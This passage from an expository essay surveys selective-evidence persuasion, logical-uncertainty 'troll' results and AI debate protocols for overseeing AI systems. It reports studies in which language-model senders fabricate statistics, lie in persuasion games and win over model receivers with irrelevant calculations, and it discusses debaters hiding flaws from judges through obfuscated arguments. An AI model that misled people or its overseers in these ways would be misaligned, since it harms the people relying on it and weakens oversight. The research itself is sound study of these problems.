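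If the defendant had stayed, the prosecutor could have argued that a guilty person would certainly stay to avoid suspicion. The same calculation would have raised the judge's belief to 0.6. Her belief doubles whatever the defendant does, so the averaging constraint no longer protects her. The error comes from letting the prosecutor choose the explanation after seeing the facts. Stories built from true posts can mislead in the same way.

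A receiver is harder to persuade when her own explanation fits the evidence well. If the judge had already given the departure a probability of 0.9, the prosecutor could have raised her belief to only 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

Competition is a less reliable remedy here than between senders who choose investigations. A defence lawyer might say that a storm was coming and anyone would have left. This explanation gives the departure a probability of 1 whether or not the defendant is guilty, so it fits better than the prosecutor's story and returns the judge's probability of guilt to 0.3. It would do so even if leaving town really were a strong sign of guilt. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition favours explanations that make the facts look inevitable, which prevents the receiver from learning anything from those facts.

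### Opinion games between language models

Several groups have since had language models play the sender and the receiver. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took claims from four collections of human arguments, including a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The sender argued for each claim, and the receiver rated how strongly it supported the claim, from 1 to 7, before and after. Cheng and You prompted both models to be fully rational and told the receiver to use Bayes' rule. The sender wrote one message in the static version and three in the dynamic version, where the receiver could ask questions between messages.

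With Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, seven senders raised support by averages ranging from 0.01 to 0.23 points in the static version and from 0.23 to 1.27 in the dynamic one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was the most persuasive in both versions. The researchers then kept DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and changed the receiver.

| Receiver | Average gain, one message | Average gain, three messages |
|---|---|---|
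| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

The receiver seems to matter more than the quality of the argument. A much weaker sender, Llama-3.2-3B, raised Mistral's support by 1.21 points with a single message, nearly as much as DeepSeek-R1 did, but had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the weaker sender for each successful persuasion raised its gain over three messages against Llama-3.1-8B from 0.21 to 0.38. The sender also became more persuasive to Mistral, which it had not trained against.

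Some of these gains could occur even with a correct Bayesian receiver. A seven-point scale has thresholds, like the judge's, so a small change in belief can raise the rating by a whole point. But if the receiver reports whichever of seven evenly spaced points is closest to its belief, a sender can gain at most one point on average this way. DeepSeek-R1 gained more than that from all three receivers over three messages. Either the receivers began with too little support for the claims, or they didn't allow for a sender who would argue for each claim whether or not it was true. Nobody can tell from the study which explanation is right, because the correct posterior for a disputed opinion is unknown.

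Cheng and You checked the receiver's updates by asking 45 people to judge 149 transcripts. The judges rated the direction of the update as reasonable 77% of the time in the first round and 85% in the third. This is weak evidence that the updates were correct, since human judges may overlook missing evidence, as many of Enke's participants did.

The gains may be larger in the dynamic version simply because it contains more argument. Cheng and You suggest that stronger models also learn to time what they disclose. Their evidence is that these models' later messages differ more in meaning, but this doesn't show that the models were holding anything back.

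The senders could also make things up. In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 supports its claim with several precise statistics and a university study, but nothing in its prompt required these to be real. According to the receiver's prompt, the sender wants to influence it but "still uses the information objectively". A receiver that relied on this description had less reason to doubt the sender's claims.

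### Games with a known solution

Two other studies compare models' play with what theory predicts. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) translate three textbook games, including the prosecutor's, into ordinary language. Their prosecutor selectively presents existing evidence rather than designing an investigation, because a realistic one would be hard for a language model to design. An algorithm repeatedly searches for better instructions for each side, such as what tone to take or how much detail to give, until it finds no improvement for either. To imitate commitment, the researchers include the sender's instructions in the receiver's prompt.

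Li and colleagues report that the resulting behaviour roughly matches the theory. Senders described guilty defendants accurately and sometimes described innocent ones as guilty, which the researchers call lying. The translation changed the game, because the prosecutor in the original truthfully reports the result of an imprecise test, while the sender in the language version sometimes calls a defendant guilty despite knowing that the defendant is innocent.

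Removing the sender's instructions from the receiver's prompt had little effect on how often senders lied. Li and colleagues suggest that commitment can arise without an explicit promise when a sender has a reputation to protect. Alternatively, the search may have found receiver instructions that worked well against the sender's habits, so that the receiver never had to reason about the sender's rule. In a five-round version where receivers could remember earlier messages and punish deception, senders cycled between honesty and lying before settling on a fairly low rate of lying.

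Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that the sender in Bayesian persuasion has two advantages, private information and the right to propose the rule. A receiver who can threaten to ignore the sender might be able to bargain for a better rule. In one of their games, a professor recommends students to an employer. A third of the students are strong, and the employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. If the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones, the professor's expected payoff is (1 + 2x)/3 and the employer's is (1 − 2x)/3. A professor who sets the rule alone will choose x = 1/2, which gives the employer an expected payoff of 0. Full honesty (x = 0) gives each 1/3.

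The researchers first screened five models on 62 settings with known solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between their answers and the theory. The three models without extended reasoning scored between 0.28 and 0.49. In long-term persuasion games with a fixed proposer, o3 took 0.66 of the available 0.67 as proposer. When the roles alternated, the final proposer's average payoff over only 12 runs fell to 0.49, about halfway between an equal split and taking everything.

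These results suggest that some reasoning models can work out the consequences of a selection rule when they are given the full rule, though the screening result suggests that many models cannot. But players in these games negotiate over the rule itself and have no body of evidence to choose from.

### Promises that nothing enforces

A sender in an ordinary conversation usually can't commit to a rule for what it will say. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the sender describe its own honesty instead. A car salesman might say there is an 80% chance he would lie about a bad car. The receiver is supposed to use this admission to judge how far to trust the recommendation.

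In one of their scenarios, a farmer is deciding whether to try vertical farming. It will succeed with probability 0.8, for a gain of 1, and fail with probability 0.2, for a loss of 5. The expected value is −0.2, so he should refuse. The sender's assigned rule is to recommend vertical farming whenever it would succeed and 30% of the time when it would fail. If the farmer believes the sender follows this rule, a recommendation raises the probability of success to 0.8/0.86 = 0.93 and the expected value to 0.58.

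But the sender benefits whenever the farmer accepts, and nothing forces it to keep to the 30%. A sender acting in its own interest would recommend vertical farming every time, so its recommendation would carry no information and the farmer should still refuse. He and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptical receiver could doubt any such promise, and rely on the admission of partial dishonesty to make the promise believable.

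When the researchers supplied the relevant figures and the sender explained its calculation, language-model receivers accepted in 98% of cases with either GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3.1 as the sender. Plain persuasion succeeded in 63% of cases with GPT-5 and 58% with DeepSeek-V3.1. When the models had to work out the figures themselves, a version in everyday language succeeded most often, in 96% of cases with both senders, compared with 83% and 84% for plain persuasion.

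Another experiment tested whether receivers followed the sender's calculation. DeepSeek-V3.2 played both sender and receiver, and the researchers altered the sender's mathematics but kept its format.

| Calculation in the message | Accepted, receiver told about Bayesian persuasion | Accepted, receiver not told |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 55% |
| Irrelevant to the decision | 75% | 47% |
| Incorrect | 56% | 26% |

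Receivers noticed many of the errors, but a calculation irrelevant to the decision was almost as persuasive as a correct one. Receivers also paid less attention to the stakes when the argument used everyday language. When the researchers tripled the possible loss, acceptance of the version with explicit calculations fell from 96% to 31%, while acceptance of the everyday version fell from 58% to 50%.

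These rates do not measure how often accepting was the right decision. The published set-up of the farming scenario does not specify whether the method would succeed, so a recommendation cannot be true or false.

### Checkable claims and real trial evidence

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses games in which each case has a known true state. A sender describes a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car, and may omit, exaggerate or invent details. The receiver can pay to check some of the claims, then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out. A sender caught lying by a perfectly reliable check is penalized.

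Among five models, those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. Senders shifted between invention, exaggeration and omission depending on how easily the receiver could check their claims. Mahmud and colleagues also measure pessimism, defined as how far below the prior average the receiver estimates the attributes that the sender omitted. This directly tests whether a receiver treats omission as bad news, but not whether it is pessimistic enough, which depends on what the particular sender tends to omit.

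In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a scripted sender that could not lie. They took evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and presented it to language models in three equal batches. One condition began with the evidence most favourable to conviction, and the other showed the same items in reverse order. The rates below show how often models told to follow Bayes' rule convicted after the first batch.

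| Receiver | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 31% |

A truthful prosecutor who could stop after the first third of the evidence would therefore get GPT-5 to convict in 87% of trials. The models did not know that anyone had arranged the evidence, so the result doesn't show what they would do if warned.

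Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap between the two conditions partly to a bias towards early evidence. But after the first batch the two groups had seen different evidence, so even a perfect reasoner could have reached different verdicts. Only the third round can show an order effect, because by then both groups have seen all the evidence.

The study also compares the models' beliefs with approximate Bayesian posteriors and finds a moderate correlation for the larger models. These posteriors come from naive updating, so a model that matched them perfectly would have no protection against a sender who presents evidence selectively.

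### How far the games test selective truth

A direct test would need a sender limited to true evidence, a receiver given the selection rule, and a correct posterior to compare with the receiver's answer.

| Study | Could the sender lie? | Did the receiver know the selection rule? | What was the result compared with? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and You | Yes | No, only that the sender wanted to influence it | The receiver's earlier rating |
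| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the sender's instructions | The theoretical equilibrium |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Yes | Theoretical payoffs |
| He and colleagues | Yes, including about its own rule | Only what the sender claimed | Acceptance under plain persuasion |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Yes, at the risk of a penalty | No, but it knew the sender's goals | The true state |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | A posterior that ignores selection |

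None of the six studies meets all three requirements in a setting where the sender selects from a body of evidence. The Old Bailey game could come close if the researchers told the receiver how the sender had ordered the evidence, but someone would still have to work out the correct posterior for each trial. The ten-sign diamond box would be simpler. A researcher could show a model the same four signs under each of the arguer's possible rules and see whether its answers changed with the rule.

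## Reasoners that cannot work out all the consequences of what they know

The buyers and judges in the proofs so far may lack facts, but they always see what follows from the facts they have. Real reasoners often don't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output. Someone may know the program but not its input, which could depend on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know everything about the set-up but not have done the calculation, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They could work out the digit by thinking alone, without the observation needed to settle the coin toss. Doubt about the digit is an example of logical uncertainty, which also covers any mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

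Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace awareness of the problem to at least I. J. Good in 1950.

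More computing power doesn't remove the problem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. If every true statement must have probability 1, and probabilities treat "for all" and "there exists" in the natural way, then no formula of arithmetic can define them, so no program can compute them. The most natural weaker system relies on provability instead of truth. A formula can define its probabilities, but a program still can't compute them. Any reasoner that runs on a computer must therefore miss some consequences of what it knows.

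### Misleading a reasoner with valid proofs

A sender can use only true statements to mislead a reasoner that cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. This result comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) describes a "troll" who shows a mathematician valid proofs one at a time, choosing them to move the mathematician's belief in some unproved statement A.

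Suppose the mathematician gives A a probability of 1/2, and thinks that if A is true, another statement B has a probability of 1/2. That puts 1/4 on both being true, 1/4 on A being true and B false, and 1/2 on A being false. The troll now proves that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, leaving 1/4 for A against 1/2 for not-A, so the probability of A drops to 1/3. In general, if A starts at p, the new probability is

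(p/2) / (p/2 + 1 − p) = p / (2 − p).

If the troll repeats the step with a new B each time, the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, because each proof halves the odds. Seven proofs bring it below 1%. The troll can also raise the probability by proving that not-A implies various statements. Three such proofs would take it from 1/9 back to 1/2, and three more would take it to 8/9.

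A drop like this is sometimes reasonable. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and someone who finds the conclusion absurd may come to doubt the axiom. The troll's proofs needn't reveal anything so relevant to A.

### Why the troll never runs out of proofs

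The troll picks a B that is a theorem, meaning it can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. "A implies B" is then a theorem too, whatever A is. So the troll only needs a theorem that the mathematician gives a probability of 1/2 or less, assuming A.

Suppose there were no such theorem. Assuming A, the mathematician would give every theorem a probability above 1/2, and every refutable statement a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program that calculated these probabilities could answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable statement, and would always give some answer to any other statement.

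No program can do this. Let S be the claim that the program answers "no" when given S. A technique of Gödel's lets us write S as a statement of arithmetic. If the program answers "no", a record of its calculation proves S, so it should have answered "yes". If it answers "yes", the record refutes S, so it should have answered "no". There must therefore be a theorem that the troll can use. Each proof changes the mathematician's probabilities, but a program can still calculate the new ones, so the argument applies again.

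Demski's proof takes it as known that no such program can exist. It also does not address the fact that a program that can only approximate probabilities might never establish whether a probability is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. This is easy to repair, since the same reasoning guarantees that some theorem has a probability of at most 0.51, and a proof using that theorem still cuts the odds almost in half.

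The result applies to a mathematician who meets four conditions:

- A program can calculate their probability for any statement.
- Their probabilities obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not".
- They give no theorem a probability of zero.
- They update by Bayes' rule on each theorem they see.

Demski credits this version mainly to Scott Garrabrant. In Demski's own version, the mathematician updates on the fact that a statement is provable instead of on the statement itself, and is still vulnerable under slightly different conditions.

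The trick depends on the troll proving only that A implies B when he could have proved the stronger statement B. If the mathematician thinks B is equally likely whether or not A is true, a proof of B would return her probability for A to 1/2. A human reader might notice that the troll's proof establishes B without ever using A, but the mathematician in the model considers only its final line.

The troll can forever push up and down the probabilities of statements that have neither a proof nor a refutation, though it may not matter much what anyone believes about those. The troll can also make the mathematician almost certain of something that later turns out to be refutable. Demski is more worried that a reasoner could do this to itself by happening to find proofs in a misleading order.

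### Predicting the troll

The mathematician updates naively, treating each theorem as a bare fact and ignoring who chose it. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a ball pit. When someone shows you balls from the pit, what you can infer from their colours depends on whether the person picked them at random. A mathematician who expected to see many proofs against A would have little reason to update when they arrived.

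A follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), shows that prediction alone is not enough. Its troll simply goes through all the theorems of arithmetic in turn, proving each time that A implies the next one. Each proof multiplies the odds of A by the probability the mathematician had given that implication, assuming A. A mathematician who learned to predict the theorems would give later ones probabilities close to 1, so one might expect the odds to level off.

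But the odds could stay above some positive number only if the mathematician gave a positive probability, assuming A, to all the theorems being true together. After enough proofs, that probability would exceed 1/2. Every remaining theorem would then have a probability above 1/2, which would again give a program that separates theorems from refutable statements. So the odds must fall towards zero, even if the mathematician has far more computing power than the troll. Someone who had already proved each theorem before the troll got to it would be safe, because the troll's proof would give them nothing to update on.

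### The untrollable mathematician

Sam Eisenstat avoided this problem by changing what the mathematician updates on. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), Demski's account of the idea, gives every sentence S a positive probability μ(S), and these probabilities sum to 1. The mathematician imagines that nature announces sentences one by one, drawing each at random according to μ and skipping any that contradicts the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The mathematician's probability for a sentence A is the chance that A appears somewhere in the sequence. On seeing a proof of S at step n, the mathematician updates on the event that S was the nth sentence announced. This is selection-aware updating with a fixed assumption about the selection rule.

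However many proofs the troll has shown, A could still be the next sentence announced unless something has already contradicted it. The same is true of not-A. So as long as A remains undecided,

μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not-A).

The probabilities also converge whatever order the troll uses, and their limits depend only on which sentences the troll eventually shows. To see why, take a large but finite group of sentences that includes A, chosen so that nature will almost certainly announce A or not-A before any undecided sentence outside the group. There are only finitely many logical connections within the group, and once the troll has revealed all the ones it ever will, further theorems can barely affect A's probability.

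These guarantees are weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more, and the lower bound allows the probability of any other sentence to fall below 1%. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), a cartoon version of the result, pointed out that for any such threshold, all but finitely many sentences remain open to large swings.

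The mathematician also never learns what the troll is doing. After a thousand proofs chosen to discredit A, they still expect the next sentence to be a random draw from μ. Another comment compares this to watching someone reveal only blue blocks from a mixed pile and never learning to expect another blue one. The mathematician checks only for contradictions involving "and", "or" and "not", so they can give positive probability to combinations of statements that a longer proof would rule out.

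A mathematician who could find patterns in what the sender shows would be an obvious improvement. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) looks for a version of Eisenstat's prior that draws programs that list sentences, instead of drawing single sentences.

### A listener who tries to learn the selection rule

There is a limit to how far that improvement can go. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), considers a listener who hears a series of claims and tries to work out how the speaker chooses them. Demski asks three things of the listener:

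- **A rich set of hypotheses.** For any list of statements that some program could produce, the listener gives a positive probability to the speaker working through that list.
- **Trust in the speaker's honesty.** The listener is certain of X on the condition that the speaker claims X at some time. The speaker can leave things out but never lies.
- **Minimal consistency.** The listener's probabilities for X and not-X add up to no more than 1.

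If a program can calculate a listener's probabilities, that listener cannot meet all three conditions. Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order. The listener gives this hypothesis some probability at the start, perhaps one in a thousand. Each new claim fits it and rules out some competing hypotheses, so after enough claims its probability passes 1/2.

At that point the listener must think it more likely than not that the speaker will eventually claim any given theorem. Since the speaker is honest, the listener must also think each theorem more likely than not to be true, and each refutable statement more likely than not to be false. This again yields the impossible program. A Bayesian who believes in the list must already believe everything on it, including theorems the speaker won't reach for a billion years, and this is a problem even if the speaker's next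 claim is easy to predict.

One commenter asked why the listener couldn't believe that the speaker was listing theorems but be wrong about which statements were theorems. Demski replied that Bayesian probability doesn't allow this, because a statement implied by a hypothesis has probability 1 given that hypothesis, whether or not the listener has worked out the implication.

The same reader argued that the result has little to do with filtered evidence, since the trouble comes from reasoning about everything a program will ever output. Demski partly agreed, and said that as research the result would be better presented as a limit on improving Eisenstat's prior. This seems right, as the speaker in the proof isn't trying to mislead anyone. But the result still matters for selective evidence. The usual advice is to learn the speaker's selection rule and account for it, and here the listener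 can't fully do that even when the speaker is honest and follows a simple rule.

Another commenter blamed the honesty condition for covering everything the speaker will ever say, and suggested limiting it to claims the speaker has already made or will make within the next thousand steps. A listener could learn this weaker rule using hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open. The listener would then correctly answer any question that the speaker had settled or was about to settle. Demski objected that such a listener couldn't consider the possibility of a perfectly honest speaker, and found this unsatisfying and possibly a concern for AI safety.

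### Reasoners that update in other ways

The theorems apply only to reasoners that follow Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that doesn't follow it and that resists trolling. They treat its probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in A pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. They require that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. If a troll could swing the price of A between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so the swings must eventually stop. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm for setting the prices, but call it impractical. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, so a troll might still mislead it for a very long time.

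A reasoner can rationally depart from Bayes' rule when it updates on proofs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), Demski argues that a reasoner can trust the beliefs it will have after seeing a proof without being able to predict them. Those later beliefs then needn't match its present conditional probabilities, though Bayes' rule would require them to.

A language model may violate several of the trolling theorem's conditions at once. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation may not add up to 1, and it need not update by Bayes' rule when shown a proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a sender can use valid proofs to move a model's beliefs wherever the sender likes. But falling outside the theorem doesn't make a model safe. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, an irrelevant calculation persuaded model receivers almost as often as a correct one, though it would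 not have persuaded a careful Bayesian.

These limits also apply only when there are infinitely many statements to consider. The ten-sign diamond box has only 1,024 possible combinations of signs, so a program that knows the arguer's rule can calculate the correct posterior exactly. If a model gets that problem wrong, these theorems don't explain the error.

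## What has been proved about debate between AI systems

A receiver who cannot tell what a sender has left out may do better to hear from a second sender who knows. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this idea to train AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do, and each learns from whether it wins. The method is only useful if telling the truth is the best way to win. Several groups have since proved that truth-telling is the best strategy under various assumptions about the debaters, the judge and the structure of the argument.

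### An opponent who can supply what is missing

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, Bob suggests Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each new fact could change the verdict, and the other debater had a reason to leave it out.

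The debaters, unlike lawyers, choose what to argue for and may both give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Their own experiment used a small game in which debaters revealed true pixels of a hidden image.

### Settling a large claim by checking one number

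Their main theoretical example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are actually 172. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If she says 97 below 512 and 76 above, the second count is one too high, so Bob points to the upper half and Alice has to split that. At each split, at least one of her two counts must be wrong, because they have to add up to a wrong total. After ten splits she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 1,001 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 7 × 11 × 13, and Bob wins.

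The judge has done ten additions and tested one number. Doubling the range adds just one split, so about 330 splits would cover all numbers of up to 100 digits. If Alice had said 172, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. One helper lets it also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check once found. Two debaters who play perfectly let it answer every question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. An example is who wins a board game of limited length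 under perfect play. The proof relies on the fact that any PSPACE question can be written as "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move…", with a quick check at the end. A debate plays out one path through those moves.

The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to one that is wrong. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The method depends on Bob choosing where to look, because a judge who read 23 bits chosen by Alice would learn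 almost nothing. Both proofs assume Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always knows where the error is.

### When one flaw is enough to lose

Alice loses the prime-counting debate even if all her other counts are correct, because under the proposal any debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's points and ignoring the rest. Without this rule, the judge would have to examine every branch of the argument. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges will find the rule unnatural, and may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the debater who made it has been caught misleading them on another.

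The rule is also awkward when a case rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose Alice honestly argues that the sealed box from the earlier example holds a diamond, because it has eight of the ten signs. Bob replies that 40% of empty boxes also have a blue stamp. He is right that the stamp proves little, but a judge who counted this as a flaw would reject a strong case. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. If Alice says the stamp is 1.5 times as common on boxes with diamonds, Bob's reply doesn't contradict her. Irving and colleagues add that the approach needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

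Stating confidence doesn't stop the clever arguer, who names four signs that are present and describes the strength of each correctly, but ignores the six missing signs in his total. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition. The ten signs meet that condition because they are independent, so the logarithms of their likelihood ratios can be added. The arguer would have to account for all ten, and the judge could catch him by checking one sign. It is less clear what happens when the pieces interact, as when several reports share one origin.

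Irving and colleagues also leave open a problem caused by chance. Suppose Alice has to simulate a share price that is equally likely to rise or fall each day, and she reports twenty rises in a row. Each rise is plausible, so Bob can't point to a faulty step, although the whole sequence had less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Bob could point out that the total rise is implausible, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a giveaway always exists. He could also offer a second simulation with a different outcome, but a dishonest debater could do the same to discredit a typical simulation.

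### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by choosing how to split a claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone multiplies two very large primes and asks whether the result is prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice says that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which.

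This is an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Nearly everything Alice says is true, and she doesn't know which part is false. If each round has ten parts, the debate lasts five rounds and there is one flaw at the bottom, Bob has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it by picking at random. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a long and correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

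One earlier fix required Alice to write out her whole argument in a form the judge could follow, so that Bob could search it. This works, but it loses the main advantage of debate, which is that most of the argument can go unexamined.

### Making the first debater find the error

Prover-estimator debate shifts the job of finding a mistake to the prover. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true, accounting for how the parts depend on one another. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities contradict his earlier ones in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the judge's own decision replaces Bob's estimate.

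Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says exactly one part is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives every part a 0.9 probability of being true. Alice might pick a part and say 0.9 is too low. If the next step reveals the truth, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob has rejected the claim without finding the flaw.

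But Bob could treat a true claim in the same way. If all ten parts are true and the claim needs every one of them, his estimate for each part is off by only 0.1, while his verdict on the whole is completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true claim to have a stable split. If each part's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the answer to the whole claim changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

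where a smaller ρ means a more stable split. The ten-part argument has a ρ of 10. Now suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. Bob can't reject this claim without being badly wrong about individual studies, which gives Alice an error to point to.

The theorem shows that an honest Alice who can answer every part and has a stable split earns an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying lowers her reward even if she obfuscates.

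Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor if each claim has few parts. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is over a billion when q is 10. His guarantee is an average over questions, so he may still lose on some of them. The proof also constructs his strategy using the true answers, which nobody would have during training, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not that training will find it. The first version, published in 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem in July 2026.

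If a true claim has no stable split, Alice loses even when both debaters know that she is right. This could exclude many mathematical proofs, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical steps and using debate for the rest.

### Objecting to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that removes the need for probabilities. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that the claim is too sensitive to errors in the parts, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a part at random and the debate continues on that part.

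The table shows how likely one random pick is to find an error if Alice's overall claim is false. In the first two rows, the claim is true if a majority of 99 papers support it.

| What Alice says | Fewest errors that would make the claim false | Chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | at least 2% |
| All ten steps of a proof are correct | 1 | at least 10% |

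In the first case, Bob has a good chance without knowing anything about the papers. In the second case, he might have to check all 50 favourable papers, so the rules let him object instead.

When parts differ in importance, Bob gives each one a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible and picks parts in proportion to their weights. The smallest possible sum is ρ, the same measure of stability as before, so he picks an error with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, his chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check is at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, and about 300 debates would catch a lying Alice 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean checking 99³ items, or about 970,000.

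This guarantee is stronger than prover-estimator debate's because it holds for every question, not just on average. Following the rules honestly is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for these problems can work with substantially fewer human judgements if it can only ask for them and can't exploit how people reach them.

Random checks can also work without an opponent. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an organiser tests a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking randomly chosen requirements. If one of 20 requirements fails, 59 checks will miss it less than 5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also allow for human mistakes. Over 59 checks, an organiser who wrongly judges 1% of satisfied requirements to have failed would reject a correct schedule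 45% of the time.

### What a correct argument can leave out

The organiser has a complete list of requirements, but in a debate Alice proposes the list of parts, so she can select again. Suppose she lists 66 papers that support her claim and omits 100 that don't. Everything on her list is true, so no random check will find an error. Li and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that correct answers to the parts always give the correct answer to the whole, and that a person can easily confirm this. Their theorem therefore applies only if someone can tell when the list is incomplete.

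In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. They note that some true claims may have no compelling step-by-step argument, in which case debate would fail to establish them. For example, a researcher may know from many past projects that an idea won't work but be unable to prove it. They are more worried that some false claims may have compelling arguments. A debater could use one term in two senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

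Buhl and colleagues also consider using debate to check a research paper written by an AI system. Asking debaters whether the paper contains false claims might miss true claims that are subtly misleading. More generally, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the debaters choose to reach it.

### Merlin, Morgana and uninformative evidence

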